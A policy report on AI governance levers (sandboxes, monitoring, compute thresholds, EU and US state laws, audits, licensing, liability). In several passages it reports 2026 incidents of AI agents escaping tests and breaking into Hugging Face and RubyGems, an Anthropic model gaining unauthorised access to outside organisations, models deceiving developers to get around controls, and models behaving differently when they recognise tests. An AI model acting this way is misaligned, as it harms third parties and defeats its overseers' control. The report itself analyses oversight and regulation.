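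If a law required providers to "offer output filtering", a provider could comply by supplying a service that many customers never use. A law requiring providers to filter every answer would be stronger, but it would also need to specify which harms to filter and what error rate is acceptable.

For agents, action permissions apply before a filter checks the final answer. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program. When the agent proposes an action, the surrounding software checks it against rules. These might allow the agent to edit a file, require a person's approval before it installs new software, and forbid it to send files outside the company. Approved code then runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage if that code is harmful.

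OpenAI offers its own sandbox, while the other three providers leave more of the work to customers. A sandbox also has to contain the agent inside it, and after the 2026 incident at OpenAI, commercial availability is weak evidence that a sandbox will contain a capable agent.

An off-switch is a simpler lever. A provider can slow a customer's access, suspend the account or withdraw the model entirely. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how fast this lever works and how many innocent users it can affect.

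### Which adversaries can defeat them

Ansari rates each mechanism against dishonest developers, deployers (who run the model for others), users and fine-tuners (who retrain it), at low, medium and high levels of capability. Thirteen mechanisms are adequate against users with low capability, six against those with medium capability and three against those with high capability. For deployers, the corresponding numbers are nine, two and zero.

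The highest level includes states, which can run a model on their own machines and control the filters, logs and permissions there. Seventeen mechanisms are inadequate against a state deployer, and enclave attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits offer only partial protection. The partial rating for rate limits seems generous, because a state with enough of its own chips doesn't need a provider's permission to use more of them.

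Fine-tuners can train away a model's tendency to refuse. Account suspensions, external permission checks and filters that run as separate programs can still work after fine-tuning, as long as the fine-tuner doesn't control the computers they run on. A regulator who expects customers to fine-tune models should therefore require some safeguards outside the weights.

The four adversaries are all people or organisations. A model that tries to evade its own safeguards has no separate rating, even though monitoring of written reasoning, action permissions and sandboxing are among the main defences against one. The ratings are therefore of little use for judging how well these mechanisms would have worked in the incident at OpenAI.

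### Who can use which mechanism

Geographic limits are a primary control point in three of the four settings, more than any other mechanism. A national regulator can order companies within its territory to filter outputs or suspend customers, so five of its seven primary control points are enforcement mechanisms. Countries negotiating an agreement have more use for verification, because they need evidence acceptable to every side. They could, for example, set up a shared authority to check reports of dangerous capabilities.

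Platforms have the most primary control points, with ten, because they handle every request sent through them. They can also add their own safeguards to another company's model. For example, Google's platform checks images sent to Anthropic's models for suspected child sexual abuse material, in addition to Anthropic's own filtering. Regulating only the developer would miss this second layer, and the same model might behave differently on two platforms.

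Self-regulation has one primary control point, the monitoring of models' written reasoning. A detailed law would be hard to write because providers disclose reasoning in such different ways, but companies could agree on a common practice themselves. Google's result suggests that they should agree on how they train models as well as on what they disclose. A voluntary agreement would not bind a company that refused to join.

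Ansari compares these arrangements with monitoring in other industries. Banks look for suspicious transactions, and regulators collect reports of harm from medicines already on sale. Aviation has investigators independent of both airlines and regulators, and keeps incident reports separate from decisions about liability. The comparison with medicines fits non-model gains well, because doctors also discover some of a drug's effects only after many people have taken it. It is limited, though, because a provider can change an AI system overnight, while a drug's chemical composition stays the same.

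### What the second rater's check shows

An engineer who had not worked on the paper independently rated the readiness of seven of the 20 mechanisms, chosen at random. The engineer and Ansari gave five of them the same rating. They differed by one step on the other two, signed tool calls and the monitoring of written reasoning, which Ansari rated deployable and the engineer rated near-term.

With the ratings each person gave, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 39 per cent of mechanisms. The unweighted kappa is therefore

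(0.71 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.53.

This treats every disagreement as equally serious. Ansari had decided in advance to use quadratic weighting, under which a disagreement of one step counts as 1 and a disagreement of two steps counts as 4. The two raters had a total disagreement of 2, compared with about 7.7 expected by chance, so the weighted kappa is

1 − 2 / 7.7 ≈ 0.74.

The check suggests that another technically trained person can apply the scale in much the same way. The engineer worked from descriptions Ansari supplied, so the check doesn't show that the evidence was correct. The sample had only seven mechanisms, so changing one rating could move the weighted figure by about 0.13. For two of the five "deployable" ratings in the sample, the engineer chose a more cautious rating, so the headline figure of 15 may be somewhat high. Nobody independently checked the ratings for adversaries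 or settings, which involve more judgement.

### Monitoring and user privacy

Monitoring a training run mostly affects a company, whereas monitoring inference can reveal what a person asked about an illness, a divorce or an employer. Ansari compares inference monitoring to communications surveillance and notes that many places have no settled law on how much of it is allowed. Token counts reveal less than conversations do, but they are also poor evidence of misuse.

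Goemans and colleagues suggest combining several signals before anyone reads a conversation. Suppose a provider handles 100 million harmless conversations a day and its classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000. That would expose 100,000 conversations to inspection. If only one in 100 of those also used an unusual amount of compute, requiring both signals would reduce the number to 1,000.

This would protect many users, but it would miss harmful requests that need little compute. It would also tend to single out legitimate security researchers, who may discuss software flaws and run long searches for them. Exempting verified researchers would require collecting their identities. A reasonable compromise might be to inspect only the flagged part of a conversation, delete it soon afterwards if it is harmless, and let an outside body check how often staff read conversations. This may still not work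 for businesses that rent hardware and keep their workloads confidential.

### Models that run locally

Someone who runs an open-weight model on a personal computer sends no requests to a provider. When a network splits inference among many volunteers' machines, there may be no single operator who sees the whole request. Most of the 15 deployable mechanisms therefore have little or no effect on such use.

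Local hardware limits how much a user can gain from extra inference, because that gain takes compute every time. A laptop can't produce thousands of long attempts at a problem as quickly as a data centre can. Someone who needs that much compute may have to rent it, which gives cloud providers a chance to notice. Better software and smaller models will weaken this constraint, since both spread easily and need no large cluster.

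Monitoring every personal computer would be far more intrusive than monitoring a few providers, and it would affect many harmless users. For local models, it makes more sense to rely on safeguards before release and on societal resilience afterwards. This shift would be hardest on countries without frontier developers or large data centres, because their main source of influence is often rules about how people use AI, and those rules become harder to enforce when the model runs on a user's own machine.

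## How laws decide which models and companies are covered

Nobody proposes auditing every student who trains a small language model. Each lever therefore needs a trigger, a condition that decides which models or companies a rule covers. Lawmakers mostly use four kinds:

- Training compute: the rule covers models trained with more than a set number of FLOP.
- Measured capability: it covers models that reach a certain score, or can do a certain dangerous thing.
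- Company size or spending: it covers developers with enough revenue, or large enough training budgets.
- Stage: it starts to apply when a developer begins training a model, first uses it internally or releases it.

### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, using the number of parameters (the model's weights) and the number of tokens in the training data:

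training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

To process one token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4 more. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

just under the EU's line of 10²⁵. With 20 trillion tokens it is

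6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

just over it. The model crosses the line at about 16.7 trillion tokens, so a developer planning the larger run could avoid the line by using 17 per cent less data. That would probably make little difference to what the model can do.

Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and for these the formula should count only the parameters in that part. The compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts and learns from the successful ones, has to be added separately.

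### The triggers in four jurisdictions

The lower of the EU's two compute thresholds helps identify general-purpose models, which the European Commission takes to be those trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and able to generate language. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, specialised models for tasks such as transcription or weather forecasting don't count as general-purpose, even if they exceed the threshold. At an estimated 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with only 1 billion parameters would reach 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

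The higher threshold is for models with "systemic risk", whose developers have heavier duties. Under Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk), a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", and any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model's capabilities don't justify the label, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

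California, New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute compares in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 defines a frontier model partly by compute, so the law doesn't cover a model below the compute threshold, however capable it is. New York's revenue figure comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois category comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

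| Law | Model trigger | Company trigger | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | As a guide, more than 10²³ FLOP and able to generate language | None | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities (presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP), or a Commission decision | None | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 |
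| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models | Audit duty for large frontier developers | January 2027; audits from 2028 |

The 100-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore face the EU's heavier duties, but it would have used about an eighth of the compute needed to be covered by California's or New York's law.

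In the EU, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). For an original trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, so very few modifiers will qualify, even among those that remove a model's safeguards.

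### Why lawmakers count compute

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, which nobody knows for certain until it has been trained and tested. A developer knows much earlier how much compute it will use. The Commission says in its guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, that large training runs take considerable planning and that developers allocate the compute upfront. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will, so regulators can learn about a model before it has been trained.

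A high threshold also exempts nearly all other developers. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (December 2024) put the number of companies developing systemic-risk models at "a handful". Universities and small firms could tell they were exempt without running any safety tests.

A capability trigger is closer to what matters but harder to use. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of benchmarks. To apply such a definition, somebody has to test every model that might qualify, even if its developer doesn't want it tested. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar definition, covering models that outperform all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. If progress slowed, few new models would beat year-old ones, and its definition could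 cover almost no models even though they were just as dangerous as before. General benchmarks can also miss a specialised model that is poor at most things but very good at designing viruses.

Brundage and colleagues accept that proxies such as compute and revenue are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. They still recommend that any legal definition be easy to change, because a measure that works now may not work in a year.

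### Why compute can mislead

Critics mainly argue that compute is a poor guide to risk. *Beyond Training* summarises Sara Hooker's argument that the relationship between the two is unstable and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. A compute threshold also ignores how people use a model.

Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos describe four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model that is already trained, reuse components from existing models, expand an existing model, or use unusually large amounts of compute at inference, which requires no extra training. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model samples many answers or reasons for longer. Such a model would be well below the EU's higher threshold, and none of the thresholds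 the paper reviews counts inference compute.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make a broader argument, that models built on small budgets will eventually come close to the best. They start from a standard estimate of how a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls with training compute *C*:

loss ≈ 1.7 + 1,070 × C⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵.

No amount of compute gets the loss below 1.7, and each tenfold increase removes only about 30 per cent of what remains above that floor. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.06, and going on to 10²⁶ lowers it by about another 0.04. Better hardware and algorithms also help all developers. In their model, a company that increases its spending 3.6-fold every year at first gains a lead over a developer with a fixed budget, but the lead starts to shrink after a little over three years.

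Their figures for technical progress matter more for thresholds than the prediction about small developers does. They assume that better algorithms make each FLOP 2.8 times as effective every year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two years. They also assume that hardware gives 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, which would halve the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about two years. A fixed threshold would then work less well, because more small companies could afford to cross it and models as capable as those it was written for would fall below it.

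The prediction of convergence is less certain. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap-to-run models had been catching up with the best, but when they grouped models by number of parameters, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow. Their theory concerns models trained to predict human text, and they are unsure whether it holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or on their own synthetic data, as the leading ones increasingly are. Small differences in loss can also mean large differences in ability, particularly when two models compete, such as an attacker and a defender in a cyberattack.

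### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly reply that compute should be used to choose which models get a closer look, not to judge which are dangerous. *Beyond Training* also concludes that thresholds are a useful pre-screen but not a complete system of regulation. This narrower role answers much of the criticism. Gundlach and colleagues show that limiting compute may not keep a capability from spreading, but a filter only has to pick out the models likely to be the first to show a new danger. It will usually succeed if those are still the models with the most training compute.

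Using a threshold as a filter works better for models above it than for those below it. Testing can clear a harmless model that crosses the threshold, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that expert regulators could grant quick exemptions in such cases. But a dangerous model below the threshold doesn't have to be tested, so the mistake may go unnoticed until it causes harm. The filter should therefore be set low, with light duties at first, which is roughly how the EU's two thresholds work. The state laws set a higher threshold and have no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a model that falls below the threshold.

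Thresholds also need updating. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend them when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the text as consolidated in July 2026 still uses 10²⁵. The Commission would have to choose between raising the number to keep the group of covered companies small and lowering it to keep up with better algorithms.

### Covering the company instead

Some duties make little sense when applied to one model at a time. Securing a server, for example, protects all the model weights stored on it, including those of models below a legal threshold. A trigger based on the company can also cover a developer that trains five models with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. None of the models would reach a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the company would have used 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total and might know as much about building frontier models as any of its rivals.

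Revenue is attractive as a trigger because accountants already measure it and it protects start-ups from duties they can't afford. But a company can be dangerous before it sells anything. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product would escape California's heavier duties, even if it had the most capable model. California also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a fast-growing company may have a frontier model for many months before those duties apply. California does count the revenue of affiliates, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the threshold by putting its research in a separate subsidiary.

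Spending is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but training costs are usually confidential, companies can account for them in different ways, and a fixed sum buys more compute every year. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Amendments later replaced this with a revenue threshold.

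A company trigger can't entirely replace a model trigger, because a supermarket chain may have enormous revenue but only a harmless stock-forecasting model. The states therefore use both, and their heavier duties apply only to a developer that meets both conditions. This spares many harmless companies, but a dangerous developer also avoids those duties if it fails to meet either condition. Brundage and colleagues raise the alternative of several triggers, any one of which would be enough for a developer to be covered. One could be for general capability and others for specific risks such as biological weapons. That would leave fewer gaps, but more companies would have to check whether they are covered.

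### The dispute over the EU's research exemption

A law must also settle when in a model's life its duties begin. SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that the AI Act has no equally explicit provision. The Act also exempts some research and testing. The scope of that exemption became an urgent question in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, all during tests.

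The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has since sent both companies requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office had found the documents the companies provided voluntarily to be insufficient. Among other things, the office asked whether the companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

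Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this second exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as having been put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that an unnamed Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a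 virus escaping from a laboratory.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's statement that developers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Soares also reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a required report on an incident in May, when models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, thinks experts do not yet agree on whether the AI Office can use its powers over a model that its developer is still testing.

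Pistillo separates what a developer must do before releasing a model the Act already covers from whether the Act covers an unreleased model at all. The claim about a model's whole life doesn't settle the second question. A developer may well have to manage risks throughout the development of a model it later sells, and still have no obligations for one it never sells.

This gap could matter a great deal. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that a research model used only inside the company had "the broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face incident. Pistillo, who works at the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that the Act can cover such models. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the developer's own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its model into such a system is treated as having placed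 the model on the market. The exemption for testing would therefore end when staff start using the model for their work.

Each step can be disputed. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 also lifts the duties for models used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An American company could also argue that its staff use the model in San Francisco, not in the EU. Pistillo replies that the Act also covers AI systems whose output is used in the EU.

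Pistillo interprets the AI Act's exemption for scientific research by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which separates scientific research from product development. Under that law, work with a chemical counts as scientific research only if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne a year. By analogy, a commercial model that helps to build its successor would not qualify for the exemption. However, the AI Act doesn't define scientific research, so a court could interpret the term differently.

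For a model that nobody had used outside tests, Scannell's reading fits the wording of Article 2(8) better. The official's position makes practical sense, but the text doesn't say that an escape ends the exemption, and the exception for testing in real-world conditions seems meant for planned trials. The Commission has a stronger case if a company had already released the model or was using it for internal work. It may have to argue the point soon. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January.

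If the narrow reading prevails, a developer could reduce its duties in the EU by keeping its riskiest model in-house. Lawmakers could prevent this by making internal use a trigger, as California did, though they would still have to define when testing a model counts as using it.

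## How levers become legal duties

A law's effect on the developers it covers depends on which regulatory instrument it uses. The instruments, roughly from least to most coercive, are voluntary commitments, disclosure, incident reporting, registration, mandatory audits, licensing and the power to halt a model. Liability doesn't fit into this order because it applies after harm occurs, although the prospect of a lawsuit may make a company more careful beforehand.

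Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) asked in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* whether the American government could make four of these instruments work: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They concluded that each has a "regulatory alignment problem", meaning that a rule may fail to reduce the risk that prompted it, for technical or institutional reasons, or may worsen that risk or create a new one. They don't recommend leaving AI unregulated, and they close with advice on designing rules that the government could feasibly apply. Each instrument needs a lever that works and an institution with the staff, powers and standards to use it.

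### Promises and published frameworks

The main voluntary commitment is the White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems, bring in outside assessors, and have an independent board committee review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

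The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable, reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it only an ordinary user's access, and still meet the deadline. The promise would be worth much more if it specified the auditors' access and the standard they should apply. The accord's main advantage is speed, since the companies accepted dates in little more than two months.

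Disclosure laws make some promises enforceable. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and it must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

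Disclosure depends on evaluation, because a developer that tests its models badly has little worth disclosing. Disclosure also gives a cautious company a reason to keep its framework vague, because a promise only to consider further safeguards is much harder to break than a promise to stop training when a model reaches a certain score. California still has to decide how much detail to demand, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the state's law.

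The FRONTIER Act would limit this vagueness at the federal level. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill in July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks.

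Penalties differ even more than duties. California's $1 million fine equals about 44 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $12 billion a year, so the publicity would probably do more damage than the fine. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the same company could be fined up to $360 million.

### Incident reports and registers

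SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, according to The Paypers. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

These deadlines help only if the company recognises the incident, which OpenAI was slow to do in 2026. A reporting duty therefore depends on monitoring at the time of use, including logs that connect an action to a model or account. Without a separate duty to monitor, a company could have fewer incidents to report just because it monitored less carefully.

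The definition of an incident matters too. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill's July text, lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

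The last kind excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, which is sensible because a company would otherwise have to report tests that worked as intended. Loss of control has no such exception, so the break-in at Hugging Face would probably count even though it began in an evaluation. A company couldn't use the argument about testing that complicates the EU's case.

Registration lets a regulator know which companies exist before anything goes wrong. New York has opened a register for large frontier developers, and FRONTIER would create a public federal one. A register is cheap, but the developers a regulator most needs to find are the most likely to be missing from it. Finding them takes compute levers, such as cloud providers' records or power monitoring. Registration could still help with honest companies, because a regulator that receives an incident report would already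 know whom to call.

### Audits required by law

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. FRONTIER's July text would require two kinds of audit. Every large developer would hire a third party each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The very largest developers, defined by revenue and AI spending, would also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

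The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains the standard an IVO would apply. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion,

so the model could pass. Many people would refuse that gamble, especially if those who bore the risk got few of the benefits. The standard also asks auditors to forecast a model's value to society, which has little to do with what they are trained to do.

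The bill would give IVOs the right to see unredacted records and materials at any time. It would also give them a reason to look carefully, because an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It would keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended a good enough fix that the developer ignored. An IVO worried about its licence might therefore recommend every fix it could think of, which would make the important ones easier to overlook.

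The developer would still choose its IVO. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims currently rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. It proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding. FRONTIER would require IVOs to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and Congress's auditor would report each year on whether they were. An annual report might expose a captured IVO, but paying IVOs from a common fund would do more to prevent capture.

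### Licences and orders to stop

FRONTIER would license the verifiers, whereas the MONITOR Act would license the models. Senator Adam Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the verification.

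Licensing depends more on the evaluation levers than any weaker instrument does. An inconclusive test result can still go into a published report, but a licensing agency has to grant or refuse the licence. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a brief based on the article by Guha and colleagues, notes that licensing requires a dedicated agency and either clear eligibility criteria or standards for pre-release tests. Setting these up could take months or years. Licensing might also reduce safety if it burdened smaller organisations, hindered useful safety research and left a few rich companies in control of the market. High coverage thresholds would answer part of this objection, but they wouldn't solve the problem that some models recognise tests and may behave differently in them.

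The United States already has something like informal licensing. The Hoover Institution notes that the executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for testing models and ruled out reading it as authority for compulsory licensing. In the same month, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Hashim and colleagues see MONITOR as in effect formalising the administration's current approach. Formalising it might suit developers, since a statute could give them written criteria and a right of appeal.

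Any agency with this power would also need some independence from politics. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the people who test a model answer to politicians, a company might win approval by pleasing those politicians, or lose it by criticising them.

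A law can let the government halt work on a model without requiring developers to hold a licence. Under FRONTIER's July text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per day, ten times the daily maximum for most other violations, and wilful violations would be crimes.

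An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. These referrals may be the Secretary's main source of warning. The levers for carrying out the order depend on what it covers. A provider can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but confirming that a company has stopped training requires checking what its chips are doing.

Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the draft would let the government block a launch that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and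 may make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

FRONTIER has a milder version of the same weakness. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency section. A future government might then have to defend a measure like the Fable 5 directive in court on some other ground. This limit would protect developers from arbitrary orders but deprive officials of a faster way to act.

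### Liability after harm

Under liability, a court decides after the harm whether the developer should pay damages, whereas the other instruments require someone to decide in advance what the developer should do. Legislators who rely on liability therefore don't have to choose the right test or safeguard. The company knows its model best, and it has a reason to find effective tests and safeguards because it may have to pay for harm.

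Courts are already getting such cases. Duball describes a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face, in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI broke a California law on computer access and fraud. They argue that OpenAI can't use its agents' autonomy as a defense. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

Two federal proposals would make the rules clearer. A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A plaintiff would generally have to show that the company was careless. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If developers are liable even when they were careful, victims could bring claims much more easily,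 because few of them could reconstruct how a company trained and tested its model.

Even then, a victim would have to show which model acted and who was running it. Account tracing, logs and signed records of an agent's steps could provide that evidence, and audits could help a court judge whether the developer had been careful. Liability therefore relies on many of the same levers as regulation, but after harm has occurred.

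Liability works worst for the largest disasters. A company with $50 billion in assets loses no more from causing $5 trillion in damage than from causing $50 billion, so beyond that point the threat of a lawsuit can't make it more careful. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the insurer's limit. Liability seems well suited to harms such as hacking a company or misleading customers, but for a pandemic it can only supplement measures that take effect before the harm occurs.

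### Which rules use which levers

The table covers duties on developers of frontier models. "Required" means an enacted law contains the duty, even if the duty takes effect later, and "proposed" means a bill or draft contains it. The FRONTIER row follows the July text.

| | Compute | Access | Evaluation and audit | Security | Time of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and Code of Practice** | Required: notify the Commission of models above the threshold | Required: give the Commission access if it demands it. Voluntary: Code signatories give outside evaluators access | Required: developers test their own models. Voluntary: outside evaluation under the Code | Required: adequate protection of models and their infrastructure | Required: report serious incidents; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
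| **California SB 53** | Absent, except as a threshold | Absent | Required: publish and follow a framework, and report on tests. Audit absent | Required: the framework must cover the security of unreleased weights | Required: report incidents within 15 days |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Absent, except as a threshold | Absent | Required: publish a framework. Audit absent | Required: within the framework | Required: report incidents within 72 hours |
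| **Illinois SB 315** | Absent, except as a threshold | Required in effect, as far as an audit needs it | Required: annual independent audit from 2028 | Required: probably within the framework, as in California | Required: incident reports, probably much as in California |
| **White House accord** | Absent | Voluntary: no terms set | Voluntary: hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Absent for weights | Voluntary: monitoring team by 31 December; standards for controls by 31 January 2027 |
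| **FRONTIER Act** | Proposed: large developers register | Proposed: IVOs can see all records | Proposed: annual compliance audit, and IVO assessment of the largest developers | Proposed: framework with federal minimum requirements | Proposed: incident reports and emergency orders |
| **MONITOR Act** | No known duty | Proposed: through independent verifiers | Proposed: approval before release | No known duty | Proposed: power to block dangerous models |
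| **SAFE AI Act** | Proposed: possible limits on inputs to development | Proposed: government evaluators inside companies | Proposed: government tests before internal or external use | No known duty | Proposed: incident reports, human oversight and emergency orders |

The compute column has the clearest gap. None of the enacted rules appears to require anyone to check independently how much compute a developer used. The three state laws use compute only to decide who is covered, and each developer does its own calculation. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so it could challenge a suspicious figure, but only if it knew that the model existed.

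Legislators could close part of this gap without new hardware. A law could require cloud providers to check their largest customers' figures against billing records, and auditors to check the figures of developers that own their data centres.

Nearly as few legal duties cover access. Among the enacted rules, only the EU's give a public authority a clear right to examine a model, and none give independent researchers that right. The proposals differ most on access. FRONTIER would send in verifiers hired by the company, while SAFE would send in government employees. Government evaluators are less likely to depend on the company for income, but the reports about the Commerce Department's testing centre show that they may not be independent of others.

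The enacted statutes leave much of the detail about security to the developer. The AI Act, for example, uses words such as "adequate", and a company could comply with California's law by publishing a modest security plan and following it.

The last column mostly covers reporting incidents and stopping models. None of the enacted rules in the table specifically requires output filters, rate limits or customer identity checks, so the levers closest to the user remain largely voluntary, though providers already use many such tools. Leaving them voluntary may be sensible, because a filter required by statute could soon be obsolete.

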